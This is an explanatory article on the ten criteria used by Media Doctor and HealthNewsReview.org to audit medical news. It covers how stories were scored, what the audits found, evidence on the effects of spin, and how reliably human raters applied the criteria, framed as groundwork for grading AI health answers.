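# Grading AI health answers with criteria developed to audit medical news reporting

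## What are the medical news criteria, and how were stories scored?

The medical news criteria are ten questions for judging a news story about a health intervention (any treatment, test, product or procedure meant to improve health). Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia began scoring stories with them in 2004, and groups in Canada and the United States soon adopted them. The questions cover what a reader would need to know before acting on a story, such as how large the benefit is, what harms the intervention can cause, what it costs and who stands to gain. The researchers had newspapers and television in mind, but few of the questions depend on the medium, so they are a natural candidate for judging AI systems' answers to health questions.

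The criteria address omissions, which can give readers a false idea of a treatment even when every sentence in a story is accurate. On the evening of May 22, 1996, the ABC, NBC and CBS news programs all reported that alendronate, a new osteoporosis drug, could cut hip fractures by half. That was true of the trial, but none of the programs reported that 2 percent of untreated patients had broken a hip, compared with 1 percent of treated patients. Only one mentioned a possible side effect, and none disclosed that the investigator they interviewed had received money for the study from the drug's manufacturer. This case comes from *Coverage by the News Media of the Benefits and Risks of Medications* (Moynihan, Bero and colleagues, 2000), the study that led to the criteria.

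Gary Schwitzer, a former CNN medical reporter who taught journalism at the University of Minnesota, argued that health reporters have an extra responsibility because people may make medical decisions based on a story. He made this argument in *What Are the Roles and Responsibilities of the Media* (Schwitzer, Mudur and colleagues, 2005), a debate in PLoS Medicine, disagreeing with journalists who think their whole job is to be accurate and clear.

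### From one study to three review sites

Moynihan and colleagues collected 180 newspaper articles and 27 television reports from 1994 to 1998, each about one of three preventive drugs: alendronate, the cholesterol drug pravastatin, or aspirin taken to prevent heart disease. Two coders assessed every story using a form with mostly yes-or-no items, meant to limit the room for opinion. They recorded whether the story gave a number for the benefit, whether that number was relative or absolute, and whether the story mentioned any harm or any cost. The team then searched the medical literature for financial ties between the drugs' manufacturers and the experts or studies cited, and checked whether the story had disclosed them. Of the 207 stories, 83 gave no number for the benefit, and 103 of the other 124 gave only the relative figure. The team left out 37 stories in question-and-answer or "Dear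 Doctor" format, the part of a newspaper that most resembles a chatbot's answer.

David Henry, one of the researchers on that study, later helped found Media Doctor, the Australian website. Smith, Wilson and Henry explained in *Monitoring the quality of medical news reporting* (2005) that the founders extended the earlier form with questions on novelty, availability, alternative treatments, disease-mongering and the reporting of evidence. They posted most reviews within two weeks of a story's publication, hoping prompt feedback would improve the next story. Some journalists resented the reviews, and one complained that the site was trying to turn the media into a medical journal. The founders replied that they were suggesting what information a story should contain and did not want to tell journalists how to write.

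In Canada, the researcher Alan Cassels launched a sister site in late 2005 with a $20,000 government grant. He described it to The Tyee (2008), a Canadian news site, as "a sort of audit for medical journalists". Schwitzer got permission from the lead Australian researcher to use the criteria for an American site, HealthNewsReview.org, which became by far the largest of the three. Schwitzer later recalled that at its peak it had a budget of $800,000 a year and a team of 50. Teams in Germany, Hong Kong and Japan also adopted the criteria.

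Funding was a constant difficulty. The Canadian site closed first and Media Doctor Australia stopped publishing in 2012. HealthNewsReview.org ended regular reviews in late 2018 and went offline in 2022. *Visualizing the Interpretation of a Criteria-Driven System* (Liu, Alsghaier and colleagues, 2022) reports that the site's reviewers had by then assessed 2,616 news stories and 606 news releases from companies, journals and universities.

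### The ten questions

HealthNewsReview.org's version, which Schwitzer set out in *Addressing tensions when popular media and evidence-based care collide* (2013), comes to this in plain words:

1. Does the story discuss what the intervention costs?
2. Does it put numbers on the benefit?
3. Does it explain the harms and say how often they occur?
4. Does it show a grasp of how good the evidence is?
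5. Does it exaggerate a condition, or present ordinary experience as illness (disease-mongering)?
6. Does it use independent sources and identify conflicts of interest?
7. Does it compare the intervention with existing alternatives?
8. Does it make clear whether people can actually get the intervention?
9. Does it establish what is really new about it?
10. Does it rely solely or largely on a news release?

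A "yes" is a good answer to eight of these questions but a bad answer to the ones about disease-mongering and news releases, where a satisfactory verdict means the reviewers did not find the fault.

The sites worded their criteria slightly differently, and small differences can change how strict a criterion is. Reviewers using the 2005 Australian list checked whether a story *mentioned* harms and costs. The American reviewers checked whether it adequately discussed costs and explained or quantified harms. A story with one vague line about side effects might meet the Australian criterion but not the American one. Reviewers also used longer scoring guides, so the one-line versions may overstate the difference.

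### Absolute and relative effects

The question about benefits depends on a piece of arithmetic. Suppose that a company has a new drug to prevent heart attacks. Over ten years, 4 in 100 people have a heart attack without the drug and 3 in 100 have one with it. The absolute effect is the difference between the two risks:

4% − 3% = 1 percentage point

The relative effect is that same difference as a share of the starting risk:

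1 ÷ 4 = 25%

The number of people doctors must treat to prevent one heart attack is 1 divided by the absolute effect, written as a fraction. Here it is 1 ÷ 0.01, or 100 people taking the drug for ten years. Ninety-six of them would not have had a heart attack even without the drug, three have one despite taking it, and one avoids a heart attack because of it.

A reader told only that this drug "cuts heart attacks by 25%" can't tell how many people must take it to prevent one heart attack. The description is correct, but it would also be correct for a drug that lowered the risk from 40% to 30%, where treating 10 people prevents one heart attack, and for one that lowered it from 0.4% to 0.3%, where preventing one means treating 1,000 people.

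The same applies to harms. If the invented drug also raises the ten-year risk of serious bleeding from 1% to 1.5%, it causes one extra case for every 200 people treated.

| Over ten years | Without the drug | With the drug | Relative effect | Absolute effect | Per 1,000 people treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 4% | 3% | 25% lower | 1 percentage point lower | 10 fewer |
| Serious bleeding | 1% | 1.5% | 50% higher | 0.5 percentage points higher | 5 more |

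A writer promoting the drug could truthfully report that it cuts heart attacks by 25% and raises serious bleeding by half a percentage point. An opponent could truthfully report that it cuts heart attacks by one percentage point and raises serious bleeding by 50%. The last column puts both effects on the same scale, so a patient can weigh ten fewer heart attacks against five more serious bleeds.

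Moynihan and colleagues cited earlier research in which doctors and patients were keener on long-term preventive drugs when they saw the benefit in relative terms. The researchers wanted journalists to report both the relative and absolute benefit, since either figure alone is incomplete. Their coders gave credit for both if a story reported the risk in each group, because a reader can calculate both figures from those risks.

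Not every reader will work out the absolute difference in risk, and the calculation is easy to get wrong. In the PLoS Medicine debate, the journalist Merrill Goozner criticized a newspaper story that said women taking statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, were "half as likely" to have breast cancer. Further down, the story reported that 12 percent of the women took statins and that 1.4 percent of the whole group had developed the disease. Goozner concluded that doctors would have to treat 700 women to prevent one case. The correct number from those percentages is about 135, because the risk is roughly 1.5 percent without statins and 0.75 percent with them. His complaint still holds, because the newspaper left readers to do the calculation themselves. The figures also came from a review of patients' histories, so the estimate of 135 is valid only if the statins caused the difference.

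### What earned a satisfactory verdict

A story that gave benefits only in relative terms was, in Schwitzer's words, "likely to get an unsatisfactory score". For the invented drug, "25% fewer heart attacks" would usually fail, and "3 in 100 people instead of 4 in 100" would pass. In a handout for reporters, *Essential tips for medical journalists*, Schwitzer (2011) also warned against stories that reported a change in a blood test without saying whether patients lived longer or felt better. He also warned against stories so full of grateful patients that readers stopped thinking critically before they reached the data.

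The site's guidance on harms, as Liu and colleagues summarize it, called for stories to report the frequency and severity of both minor and major side effects. The phrase "common side effects" was not enough, because reviewers wanted to know how common. Many reporters missed the harms of screening tests. Drawing blood carries little risk, but a false alarm can cause weeks of anxiety and lead to a biopsy that has its own complications. Reviewers counted these effects of a false alarm as harms of the test.

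The cost criterion was easier to meet. Schwitzer explained in an interview that a story passed if it made any attempt to acknowledge cost. The Association of Health Care Journalists published the interview as a tip sheet, *Implementing the '10 criteria' in your medical research reporting*. His 2011 handout sounds stricter, because it objects to stories that call a treatment much cheaper than surgery without giving a price. He did not accept that a treatment could be too new for a story to discuss its cost. He argued that a reporter who could already discuss how well a treatment might work could also discuss what it might cost, if only by quoting the price of existing treatments.

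For the alternatives criterion, reviewers checked whether a story compared benefits and harms with those of existing treatments. Alternatives also included doing nothing for the time being or, for a screening test, not having the test. Schwitzer also wanted readers to learn that an older treatment usually has a longer record of evidence.

The evidence question covers how well a story conveys the strength of the research. Smith and colleagues stated explicitly that Media Doctor did not assess the quality of the research itself. A story could be rated satisfactory if it made clear to readers that a study was weak, and could fail if it never described the excellent trial it was reporting on. Common failures included treating a correlation as a cause, reporting animal results with no caution about whether they apply to people, leaving out how many patients had dropped out, and presenting a conference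 talk as settled science. Schwitzer's handout gives the example of a reporter who writes "a study in 25 people" without further explanation. That reporter has been "accurate but totally unhelpful", because many readers will not know that 25 is tiny.

To be rated satisfactory on the question about sources, a story had to include a comment from someone independent of the research and identify the financial interests of the people it quoted. Schwitzer called single-source health stories "journalistic malpractice". The phrase "experts believe" did not count as a source.

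Disease-mongering is the criterion that depends most on judgment. Moynihan and Henry (2006), in *The Fight against Disease Mongering*, defined it as selling sickness in a way that "widens the boundaries of illness" and enlarges the market for treatment, but conceded that an adequate working definition remained elusive. Woloshin and Schwartz (2006), in *Giving Legs to Restless Legs*, used the term for drug companies and others with similar financial interests persuading people that they are sick and need medicine. Their example was restless legs syndrome, an urge to move the legs that disables some people but is a passing nuisance for many others.

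Both definitions involve a seller with a motive, which a reviewer usually cannot establish from a news story alone. Schwitzer's working test did not require a motive. A story counted as disease-mongering if its language misrepresented the condition to the public. In the AHCJ interview, he said a reporter can do this by treating a risk factor as a disease, as when low bone density is presented as osteoporosis, by overstating how severe or common a condition is, or by turning aging, baldness or shyness into a medical problem. By this test, a writer with nothing to sell can still commit disease-mongering by repeating a company's prevalence figure.

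### How reviewers turned verdicts into stars

HealthNewsReview.org considered only stories that claimed an intervention was effective or safe. Media Doctor had a similar rule, and at first it also required that the intervention had been studied in clinical research, or was claimed to have been. Between February and September 2004, Media Doctor's Australian team found 199 candidate stories and reviewed 104. It left out some of the others because they were ineligible or duplicates, some because there were too many on one topic, and some because no reviewer was free in time.

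Two reviewers scored each Australian story. *Media Reporting of Health Interventions* (Wilson, Bonevski and colleagues, 2009) gives the fullest account of the process. The reviewers were volunteers, mostly clinicians and researchers. New reviewers had an hour of training and then worked with an experienced partner for about a year. Both reviewers received the story and any press release or journal article the team had found, and they scored it independently. They then settled differences by consensus, with a third reviewer if they could not agree. A researcher checked the scores before publication. The American site used two or three reviewers per story, drawn from medicine, journalism, public health and health research, and some were patients. The consensus scores that readers saw do not show how often reviewers agreed before they conferred.

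Reviewers rated each criterion satisfactory, unsatisfactory or not applicable. They chose "not applicable" when a question was irrelevant to the story or they lacked the information to answer it. Among the 1,854 American stories that Schwitzer tabulated in 2013, reviewers chose it 405 times for the news-release question, 291 times for costs and 4 times for evidence. A reviewer really needs to compare the story with the release to answer the news-release question, but Smith and colleagues found releases for only six of their 104 stories. Their reviewers still answered that question for 62 stories, presumably judging most of them by how they read.

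The total was the share of applicable criteria that a story satisfied. *An Analysis of News Media Coverage of Complementary and Alternative Medicine* (Bonevski, Wilson and Henry, 2008) gives the example of a story with eight rated criteria, six of them satisfactory, which scores 75%. If the reviewers had marked the two "not applicable" criteria as unsatisfactory, the story would have scored 60%. A "not applicable" verdict therefore hurts a story's score less than an "unsatisfactory" one, and a percentage based on only a few criteria would mean little. For this reason or a similar one, the Australian site Media Doctor at first posted totals only for stories with two or fewer "not applicable" verdicts, and HealthNewsReview.org had the same rule. Media Doctor later required only seven rated criteria, which allows three "not applicable" verdicts.

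Star ratings made the totals easier to read. Media Doctor first awarded zero to three stars, with three for any score above 75%, and later switched to five stars in steps of 20 percentage points. The story in the example would get two of three stars on the old scale and four of five on the new one. HealthNewsReview.org also awarded up to five stars. A story did not have to be long to score well. Schwitzer (2007), in *HealthNewsReview.org*, reported five-star newspaper stories of 529 and 566 words, although stories of 100 to 300 words had generally scored badly.

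Every applicable criterion counted equally toward the total, although Schwitzer never thought the ten were equally important. Equal weighting can hide an important omission, as one of the early Australian reviews shows. In July 2004 *The Sydney Morning Herald* reported that adding a single dose of nevirapine to an established drug reduced HIV transmission from pregnant women to their babies. The story described the research, gave the size of the benefit accurately, discussed the low cost and quoted independent experts. It scored 9 out of 10, enough for the maximum of three stars, although it didn't mention adverse effects.

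## What did the criteria show about medical news?

The nevirapine story scored unusually well, but like many others, it left out adverse effects. Media Doctor's reviewers could rate 100 of their first 104 stories on harms, and found only 29 satisfactory. American reviewers later found much the same pattern. Most stories made clear what was new about an intervention, but only a minority explained how well it worked, what harm it could do or what it cost.

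### Media Doctor's results

Smith and colleagues took the 104 stories from the websites of three broadsheet newspapers and two online news services, ABC Online and ninemsn. The newspaper stories satisfied 56.1% of the applicable criteria on average, and the online stories 40.1%. With so few stories, the size of the gap is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 23.6 percentage points. The two groups differed most on harms, where reviewers rated 44% of newspaper stories satisfactory but only 14% of online stories.

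Lack of space does not explain the gap, since online stories averaged 325 words against 370 for newspaper stories, and websites have no fixed length limit. Smith and colleagues suspected that the online services were rushing. One of their worst examples, which scored 2 out of 10, was a ninemsn story about the cholesterol drug ezetimibe. It closely followed a public relations company's press release and printed the drug's trade name in capitals, as in an advertisement. It mentioned no studies, adverse effects or costs, and it left out the limits on government subsidies for the drug, even though the press release included them.

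By mid-2008 Media Doctor had reviewed 1,230 stories, with an average score of 52%. Wilson and colleagues reported averages of 58% for broadsheets, 48% for both tabloids and online news, and 33% for two current-affairs programs on commercial television. About a third of the television stories were about improving people's looks, including one on a cellulite treatment that involved gentle exercise with the affected body parts in a vacuum. The programs also repeatedly featured a doctor who claimed to cure cancer with microwaves.

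Wilson and colleagues also published pass rates for each criterion, but the rows for harms and costs seem to be swapped in their table. In the table, the pass rate for harms rises from 13% in the first half of the period to 18% in the second, and the rate for costs rises from 27% to 36%. Yet 29% of the first 104 stories had passed on harms and 19% on costs. Bonevski and colleagues found similar rates, 29% and 15%, in 222 stories about complementary medicine. The text of the 2009 paper also reports a statistically significant improvement for harms but none for costs, which would be odd if costs had risen by nine points and harms by five. The harms figures were therefore probably 27% and 36%.

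### HealthNewsReview.org's results

Schwitzer's first published tally covered 500 American stories from a 22-month period. Between 62% and 77% of them failed to deal adequately with costs, harms, benefits, the quality of the evidence and alternatives, according to *How Well Do U.S. Journalists Cover Health News?* (Cupaiuolo, 2008). Schwitzer's 2014 paper in JAMA Internal Medicine covered 1,889 stories. Most were unsatisfactory on the same five criteria, according to *How to read health care news stories* (2014), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors.

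Schwitzer published the most detailed counts in 2013, in a table covering 1,854 stories. The last two columns here are calculated from those counts.

| Criterion | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Not applicable | Pass rate | Satisfactory, as a share of all 1,854 stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | 476 | 1,087 | 291 | 30% | 26% |
| Benefits | 623 | 1,204 | 27 | 34% | 34% |
| Harms | 626 | 1,158 | 70 | 35% | 34% |
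| Evidence | 713 | 1,137 | 4 | 39% | 38% |
| Alternatives | 781 | 1,021 | 52 | 43% | 42% |
| Sources and conflicts of interest | 1,021 | 829 | 4 | 55% | 55% |
| Availability | 1,227 | 450 | 177 | 73% | 66% |
| Disease-mongering | 1,385 | 397 | 72 | 78% | 75% |
| Novelty | 1,372 | 381 | 101 | 78% | 74% |
| Reliance on a news release | 1,329 | 120 | 405 | 92% | 72% |

(Schwitzer's paper gives 76% for availability, but its own counts work out to 73%.)

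The pass rate for each criterion is the number of satisfactory verdicts divided by the total number of satisfactory and unsatisfactory verdicts. It excludes stories rated "not applicable" on that criterion, so each pass rate covers a slightly different set of stories. These exclusions barely affect the pass rate for evidence, but they raise the pass rate for costs from 26% (476 of all 1,854 stories) to 30% (476 of 1,563).

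Neither way of counting is always better. A story about the benefits of sleeping late should not lose credit for not discussing cost. But some stories were left out of the count only because reviewers lacked information, and those stories may have had the fault being counted.

The 92% for news releases is the least trustworthy figure in the table. Reviewers marked a story unsatisfactory only if it repeated the exact wording of a release and had no independent source, so a story that paraphrased the release could pass. Another analysis of nearly the same reviews counted the question as applicable to only 230 stories, which is hard to reconcile with the 1,449 in Schwitzer's table.

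### Results from 44 studies

Media Doctor and HealthNewsReview.org chose which outlets to follow, so their results might not hold for other news. Oxman, Larun and colleagues (2022), in *Quality of information in news media reports*, looked for every study that had scored news about the effects of health interventions against explicit criteria. They found 44, most of them covering newspapers, and could combine the results of 18. Most of the others either reported their results too vaguely or were in languages that the lead researcher did not speak fluently. The study of 1,230 Australian stories was left out of the combined figures because it gave percentages without the number of stories rated on each criterion. Nobody could work out that number because some verdicts were "not applicable".

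| What news reports did | Combined estimate | 95% confidence interval | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned at least one benefit | 97% | 56% to 100% | Moderate |
| Avoided disease-mongering | 86% | 78% to 91% | Low |
| Put numbers on effects | 53% | 36% to 69% | Low |
| Covered potential harms | 40% | 23% to 61% | Low |
| Gave adequate information on alternatives | 36% | 26% to 47% | Moderate |
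| Adequately addressed conflicts of interest | 22% | 7% to 49% | Low |
| Covered costs | 18% | 12% to 28% | Moderate |
| Gave absolute effects | 17% | 4% to 49% | Low |

Nearly every report mentioned a benefit, but only about 40% covered harms. About half quantified the effect, and far fewer gave the absolute effect. Many of the reports that gave a number must therefore have given only the relative effect, as in the 1996 coverage of alendronate.

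The certainty ratings show how much confidence Oxman and colleagues had in each estimate. They used GRADE, a standard method for judging a body of evidence, and lowered the rating if studies disagreed substantially, if the confidence interval was wider than 25 percentage points, or if the risk of bias was high. Disagreement was the usual reason for a lower rating. For harms, they attributed 99% of the variation between results to real differences between the studies rather than chance. The studies covered different kinds of news and used different criteria. Some gave credit for any mention of harms, while others required an adequate explanation.

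The estimate of 17% for absolute effects is therefore very rough, but the top of its range is 49%, so most reports in these studies probably did not give absolute effects. Oxman and colleagues did not calculate an average for the quality of the evidence because the criteria differed too much in what they measured. Pass rates in the individual studies ranged from 8% to 77%.

One result was more favorable to journalists. The review found with high certainty that 82% of reports (76% to 86%) did not substitute a stand-in measure, such as a blood test, for an outcome that matters to patients. Schwitzer (2024), in a retrospective on his site, lists the uncritical use of such measures among the most common flaws. The review's figure comes from only two studies, but it suggests that this fault was much less common than omitting costs or harms.

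The 18 studies had used 208 criteria between them. Oxman and colleagues also had to decide which of these were worth combining, and they rejected 77.

Some of the rejected criteria checked whether a story was accurate. One, from the Australian list, was "Is the treatment genuinely new?", which requires a reviewer to find out whether the claim of novelty is true. Oxman and colleagues instead wanted to measure how informative a story would be if its facts were right. That makes studies easier to compare, but the combined figures do not measure factual errors, so a story that gave the wrong absolute risk could still count as having given one.

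The review also rejected total scores, which are hard to interpret and even harder to compare when studies use different scoring systems. A score of 60% might reflect missing information about harms on one list of questions and about prices on another.

The criterion "Was the research peer reviewed?" failed for a different reason. Peer review is a poor indicator of a study's quality because weak studies often pass it. Stories would therefore get credit for giving readers unreliable reassurance.

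Some important questions were missing from all the lists, including whether an average effect is misleading, as when a drug helps a few patients a great deal and does nothing for the rest.

### Did the reviews change journalism?

Some journalists did use the criteria. Schwitzer recalls hearing from reporters who showed the ten questions to editors to save passages the editors wanted to cut. In his interview with AHCJ, he described a wire-service reporter who kept the site's mouse pad, printed with the criteria, beside her as a reminder. He also mentioned an editor who offered writers a bonus for a five-star review. But people who liked the site were more likely to send him such stories. After the regular reviews ended, Nieman Lab reported that Maggie Fox, a health writer at NBC News, called the site's tone "mean-spirited" and thought the site demanded long, wordy stories that many newsrooms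 could not run.

The scores are better evidence than the anecdotes, and they show only a small improvement. In the 2005 PLoS Medicine debate, David Henry and Amanda Wilson of Media Doctor reported that Australian stories had averaged 52% in February and March 2005, up from the year before. The average for the whole period from 2004 to 2008 was also 52%, so scores cannot have risen much further. Wilson and colleagues found a statistically significant rise only in online news, of 5.1 percentage points (confidence interval 1.3 to 9.0). Time accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in online scores. Stories about complementary medicine improved by 5.4 points, but with only 222 stories the confidence interval included zero.

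American scores seemed to rise much more. In an academic analysis of HealthNewsReview.org's 1,889 reviews, which Oxman and colleagues drew on for their combined figures, the average story met just under half of the criteria in 2005–2010 and almost 70% in 2010–2013. Scores on six of the ten criteria improved significantly, but coverage of harms did not, and stories became worse at establishing what was really new.

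Most of that improvement is hard to credit to the reviews, because the site had changed which outlets it covered. CJR's *Mixed Grades for Medical Coverage* (2011) explains that HealthNewsReview.org stopped reviewing the television networks in 2009, after 228 segments averaging about two stars out of five. It then added outlets such as NPR and Reuters Health. Dropping the worst performers raises the average even if the reporting doesn't change. When the academic analysts left television out of both periods, only the improvement on disease-mongering remained statistically significant.

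Changes in who writes the news can have the same effect. *Does It Matter Who Writes Medical News Stories?* (Wilson, Robertson and colleagues, 2010) compared 1,337 Australian stories by type of author. After adjusting for differences between outlets, stories by specialist health journalists scored 12.5 percentage points higher than stories with no byline. Only eight journalists wrote all 228 of the specialist stories. If a few of them had lost their jobs, national scores could have fallen no matter how useful the reviews were.

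HealthNewsReview.org's final figures also give little sign of lasting progress. The pass rate for costs was 30% in the 2013 table and still about 30% after the site had reviewed 2,600 stories. The pass rate for sources and conflicts of interest fell from 55% to 52%. That drop in the overall rate implies that only about 44% of the stories reviewed after the 2013 table passed. The mix of outlets had changed again by then, with newcomers such as Vox and Stat, so the drop does not prove that journalism got worse either.

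Without a control group of similar journalists whose work nobody reviewed, even a steady rise in scores at the same outlets would not show that the reviews improved reporting. During those years, Australia and Britain set up science media centers to help reporters, while newspapers lost readers and cut staff. Scores might have risen without the reviews, or they might have fallen, in which case a flat trend would hide a benefit.

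A fairer test would send reviews to a randomly chosen half of a group of reporters. Raters would then score the whole group's later stories without knowing who had received reviews. None of these analyses included such a comparison. Smith and colleagues doubted from the start that simple feedback would have a major effect, and they planned to add annual report cards showing editors how their outlets compared with competitors.

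### Did better stories help readers?

A higher score is useful only if readers of higher-scoring stories are better informed. The closest evidence comes from experiments on "spin". In *Interpretation of Results of Studies Evaluating an Intervention*, Haneef, Lazarus and colleagues (2015) defined spin as reporting that makes a benefit look greater than the results show, whether or not the writer means to mislead. They found it in 88% of the stories they examined from the health section of Google News.

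In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (2019), Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, including Schwitzer, tested how spin affects readers. They chose 30 widely shared stories about drug studies, all containing spin. Ten covered laboratory or animal research, ten early non-randomized trials in people, and ten later randomized trials. The researchers wrote a second version of each story, changing the headline, removing promotional language and unjustified conclusions, and adding cautions about the limits of the research. In 18 stories they also changed or cut interviews with investigators or other experts.

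Each of 900 patients and caregivers from an online community read one of the two versions of one story. They then rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely).

| Research behind the story | Average rating with spin | Average rating without spin | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory or animal studies | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
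| Early trials without random assignment | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Later randomized trials | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

The researchers randomly assigned readers to each version, so the rewriting almost certainly caused the differences, which are large for a single reading of a short article. The sample was unusual, though. The researchers sent 80,763 invitations to get 900 readers, most of whom were women and over 50.

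The trials are good evidence that wording changes what readers believe, but weaker evidence that meeting the ten criteria helps them. The researchers did not score the stories on those criteria, and a version without spin could still omit the price or the alternatives. They also changed many things at once, so the results do not show whether the new headline, the added cautions or the missing quotes had the most effect.

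The trials also did not test whether readers' beliefs became more accurate. Adding doubts and cutting praise would probably lower the ratings of an excellent drug too. For animal and laboratory studies, the standard caution was that fewer than 1% of drugs tested at that stage are ever approved for patients. Readers of the rewritten stories still rated those drugs 5.8 out of 10 on average. They may not have treated the scale as a literal probability, but they do not seem to have become very skeptical.

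Boutron and colleagues did not measure what readers did afterwards. Evidence from outside experiments suggests that people act on health news. After controversial coverage of statins in Britain, patients became more likely to stop taking them, although researchers disagree about how much harm followed. Patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, began taking lithium after animal research and a small early study, and later research found that it did not work. These cases show that news can influence treatment decisions, but none of the studies here tested whether people who read a five-star story decide better than people who read a one-star story.

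Critical reviews do not always have the intended effect on the public either. The Australian government commissioned an expert review of the microwave cancer treatment that the current-affairs programs had promoted, and the experts found no evidence that it worked. Media Doctor had also criticized the coverage, but many of the people who responded to its reviews wanted help finding the treatment.

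## How consistently do human raters apply the criteria?

The scores in the last section all depend on reviewers' judgment. If another pair of reviewers would have given a story different verdicts, its star rating depends partly on who reviewed it.

Before HealthNewsReview.org launched, it had two reviewers code each of 30 randomly chosen stories. On average, they agreed on 74% of verdicts across the ten criteria. *Automatic Identification of Information Quality Metrics in Health News Stories* (Al-Jefri, Evans and colleagues, 2020) reports this figure from a 2011 post on the site and gives no breakdown by criterion. At that rate, two reviewers would differ on two or three of the ten verdicts for a typical story. If those differences all went the same way, one reviewer's total could be more than 20 percentage points above the other's, and 20 points is one star on a five-star scale.

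### How much of the agreement is chance?

Two reviewers who tossed coins instead of reading the stories would still agree about half the time. Kappa is a measure of agreement that subtracts what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the reviewers agreed no more often than expected by chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each reviewer passes a story. If both pass half of the stories, they will both pass a given story by chance 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5) and both fail it 25% of the time, so chance agreement is 50%. With 74% observed agreement, kappa is (0.74 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.48.

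Now suppose both reviewers pass 80% of stories. Chance agreement rises to 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the same 74% agreement gives a kappa of 0.19. Counting the verdicts on 100 stories shows why the second pair is less reliable.

| Verdicts on 100 stories | Each reviewer passes 50 | Each reviewer passes 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass the story | 37 | 67 |
| Both fail the story | 37 | 7 |
| One passes it, the other fails it | 26 | 26 |
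| Observed agreement | 74% | 74% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0.48 | 0.19 |

In the last column, each reviewer fails 20 stories, but they agree on only seven. A journalist whose story failed could reasonably reply that another reviewer would probably have passed it.

The pass rates the site later published ranged from 30% for costs to 92% for news releases. If the two reviewers in the 30-story test passed stories at those rates, they would have agreed about 60% of the time by chance, and their kappa over all ten criteria would have been about 0.35. Counting "not applicable" as a third verdict raises the estimate to about 0.45. Both estimates are rough because the published rates come from consensus verdicts on other stories. Researchers commonly call a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", so the reviewers' agreement was probably fair to moderate.

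An average over ten criteria can also hide low agreement on one of them. Reviewers who agreed 77% of the time on nine criteria and 47% of the time on the tenth would still average 74%, even though tossing coins would give about the same agreement on the tenth. Agreement can vary widely between questions in practice. In *Health Care Apps Reported in Newspapers*, two coders answered 19 questions about each article, and their kappas ranged from 0.42 to 0.89.

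Kappa can also mislead, especially when nearly every verdict is the same. Sallam, Barakat and Sallam (2023), in *Pilot Testing of a Tool to Standardize the Assessment of the Quality*, introduced CLEAR, a five-item questionnaire for AI health answers. Two raters used it to score four chatbots' answers to five questions, such as whether kissing can transmit AIDS, so each rater gave 25 ratings per chatbot. Their kappa was 0.875 for ChatGPT-3.5 and only 0.348 for Microsoft Bing, although the published scores and kappas imply that they gave identical ratings on 23 of the 25 items for ChatGPT-3.5 and 22 for Bing. Kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance, which was very high for Bing because the raters gave it top marks almost every time, with an average score of 24.4 out of 25. Chance agreement was lower for ChatGPT-3.5 because it had one very poor answer among its good ones, and both raters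 marked it down.

Gwet's AC1 is less sensitive than kappa to lopsided verdicts. *Inter coder agreement in qualitative coding*, a guide for researchers, lists it among the alternatives to kappa. With two possible verdicts, chance agreement under AC1 is twice the pass rate times the fail rate. If reviewers pass 80% of stories, chance agreement is 32%, and 74% observed agreement gives an AC1 of 0.62. If they pass half, the same observed agreement gives an AC1 of 0.48, equal to kappa.

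AC1 would have better reflected agreement among the raters of Bing's answers, but it overstates agreement among the reviewers in the last column of the table. Those reviewers mostly disagreed about which stories had failed, yet their score was 0.62, which sounds substantial. Because an audit is meant to find faults, the counts of shared and split verdicts are more informative than either statistic alone.

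### Media Doctor's reliability figures

Media Doctor published kappas of 0.49 to 0.74 for its criteria, based on a pilot test in which seven reviewers scored nine articles. Smith and colleagues gave only the range, so readers can't tell which criterion had the lowest agreement. Seven of the site's ten reviewers had helped pilot the form and the review process, and people who know a form that well will probably agree with each other more than new reviewers would.

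Nine articles are also too few to test a criterion that stories rarely fail. Of the first 104 stories on the site, nine failed the disease-mongering criterion. At that rate, a sample of nine articles would contain about one failure, and changing a single verdict could change kappa substantially.

The site's later papers relied on the pilot. Bonevski and colleagues quoted its kappas for their 222 stories about complementary medicine. They did not measure agreement again, explaining that the stories had the same structure as others and the form needed no changes. Wilson and colleagues called the rating instruments "validated" in their 2009 study of 1,230 stories and cited the 2005 paper. Wilson and colleagues also used the word "validated" in their study of who writes medical news, which covered 1,337 stories, but gave no reliability figure there.

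The academic analysis of HealthNewsReview.org's 1,889 reviews tested how consistently its coders recorded plain facts about each story, such as whether it was about surgery, and found very high agreement on 36 reviews. The coders took the verdicts on the ten criteria from the site, so the test doesn't show whether other reviewers would have reached the same verdicts.

### Why reviewers disagree

Raters can agree closely when the question is narrow. In *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*, an analysis of medical news on the website of the German physicians' journal, two raters had a kappa of 0.95 on headlines. Agreement with a third rater was lower, at 0.69, because of a misunderstanding about one item, which the raters resolved through discussion. Training can prevent that sort of disagreement.

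Whether a story mentions a price is a similarly narrow question, but it is harder to judge whether the story *adequately discusses* costs. HealthNewsReview.org's reviewers don't seem to have had a fixed standard for this. In the AHCJ interview, Schwitzer set a low bar and said that the 70% of stories that failed were "simply not acknowledging cost at all". Yet Al-Jefri and colleagues describe a story that failed even though it gave a price of $2,400. The reviewers considered its account of costs incomplete, partly because it left out the possible cost of treating later side effects.

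In the same examples, reviewers were lenient on harms with one story, which passed although it apparently said little more than that the treatment had few side effects. That fell short of the site's own guidance. Reviewers were strict on sources with a story that reported a consortium's findings, and wanted another source with deep knowledge of the field. Some reviewers also looked beyond whether a benefit was statistically significant and questioned whether it was large enough to matter to patients. Al-Jefri and colleagues chose these cases because a computer program had disagreed with the reviewers, so they are unusual, but they show that the written guidance left room for different verdicts.

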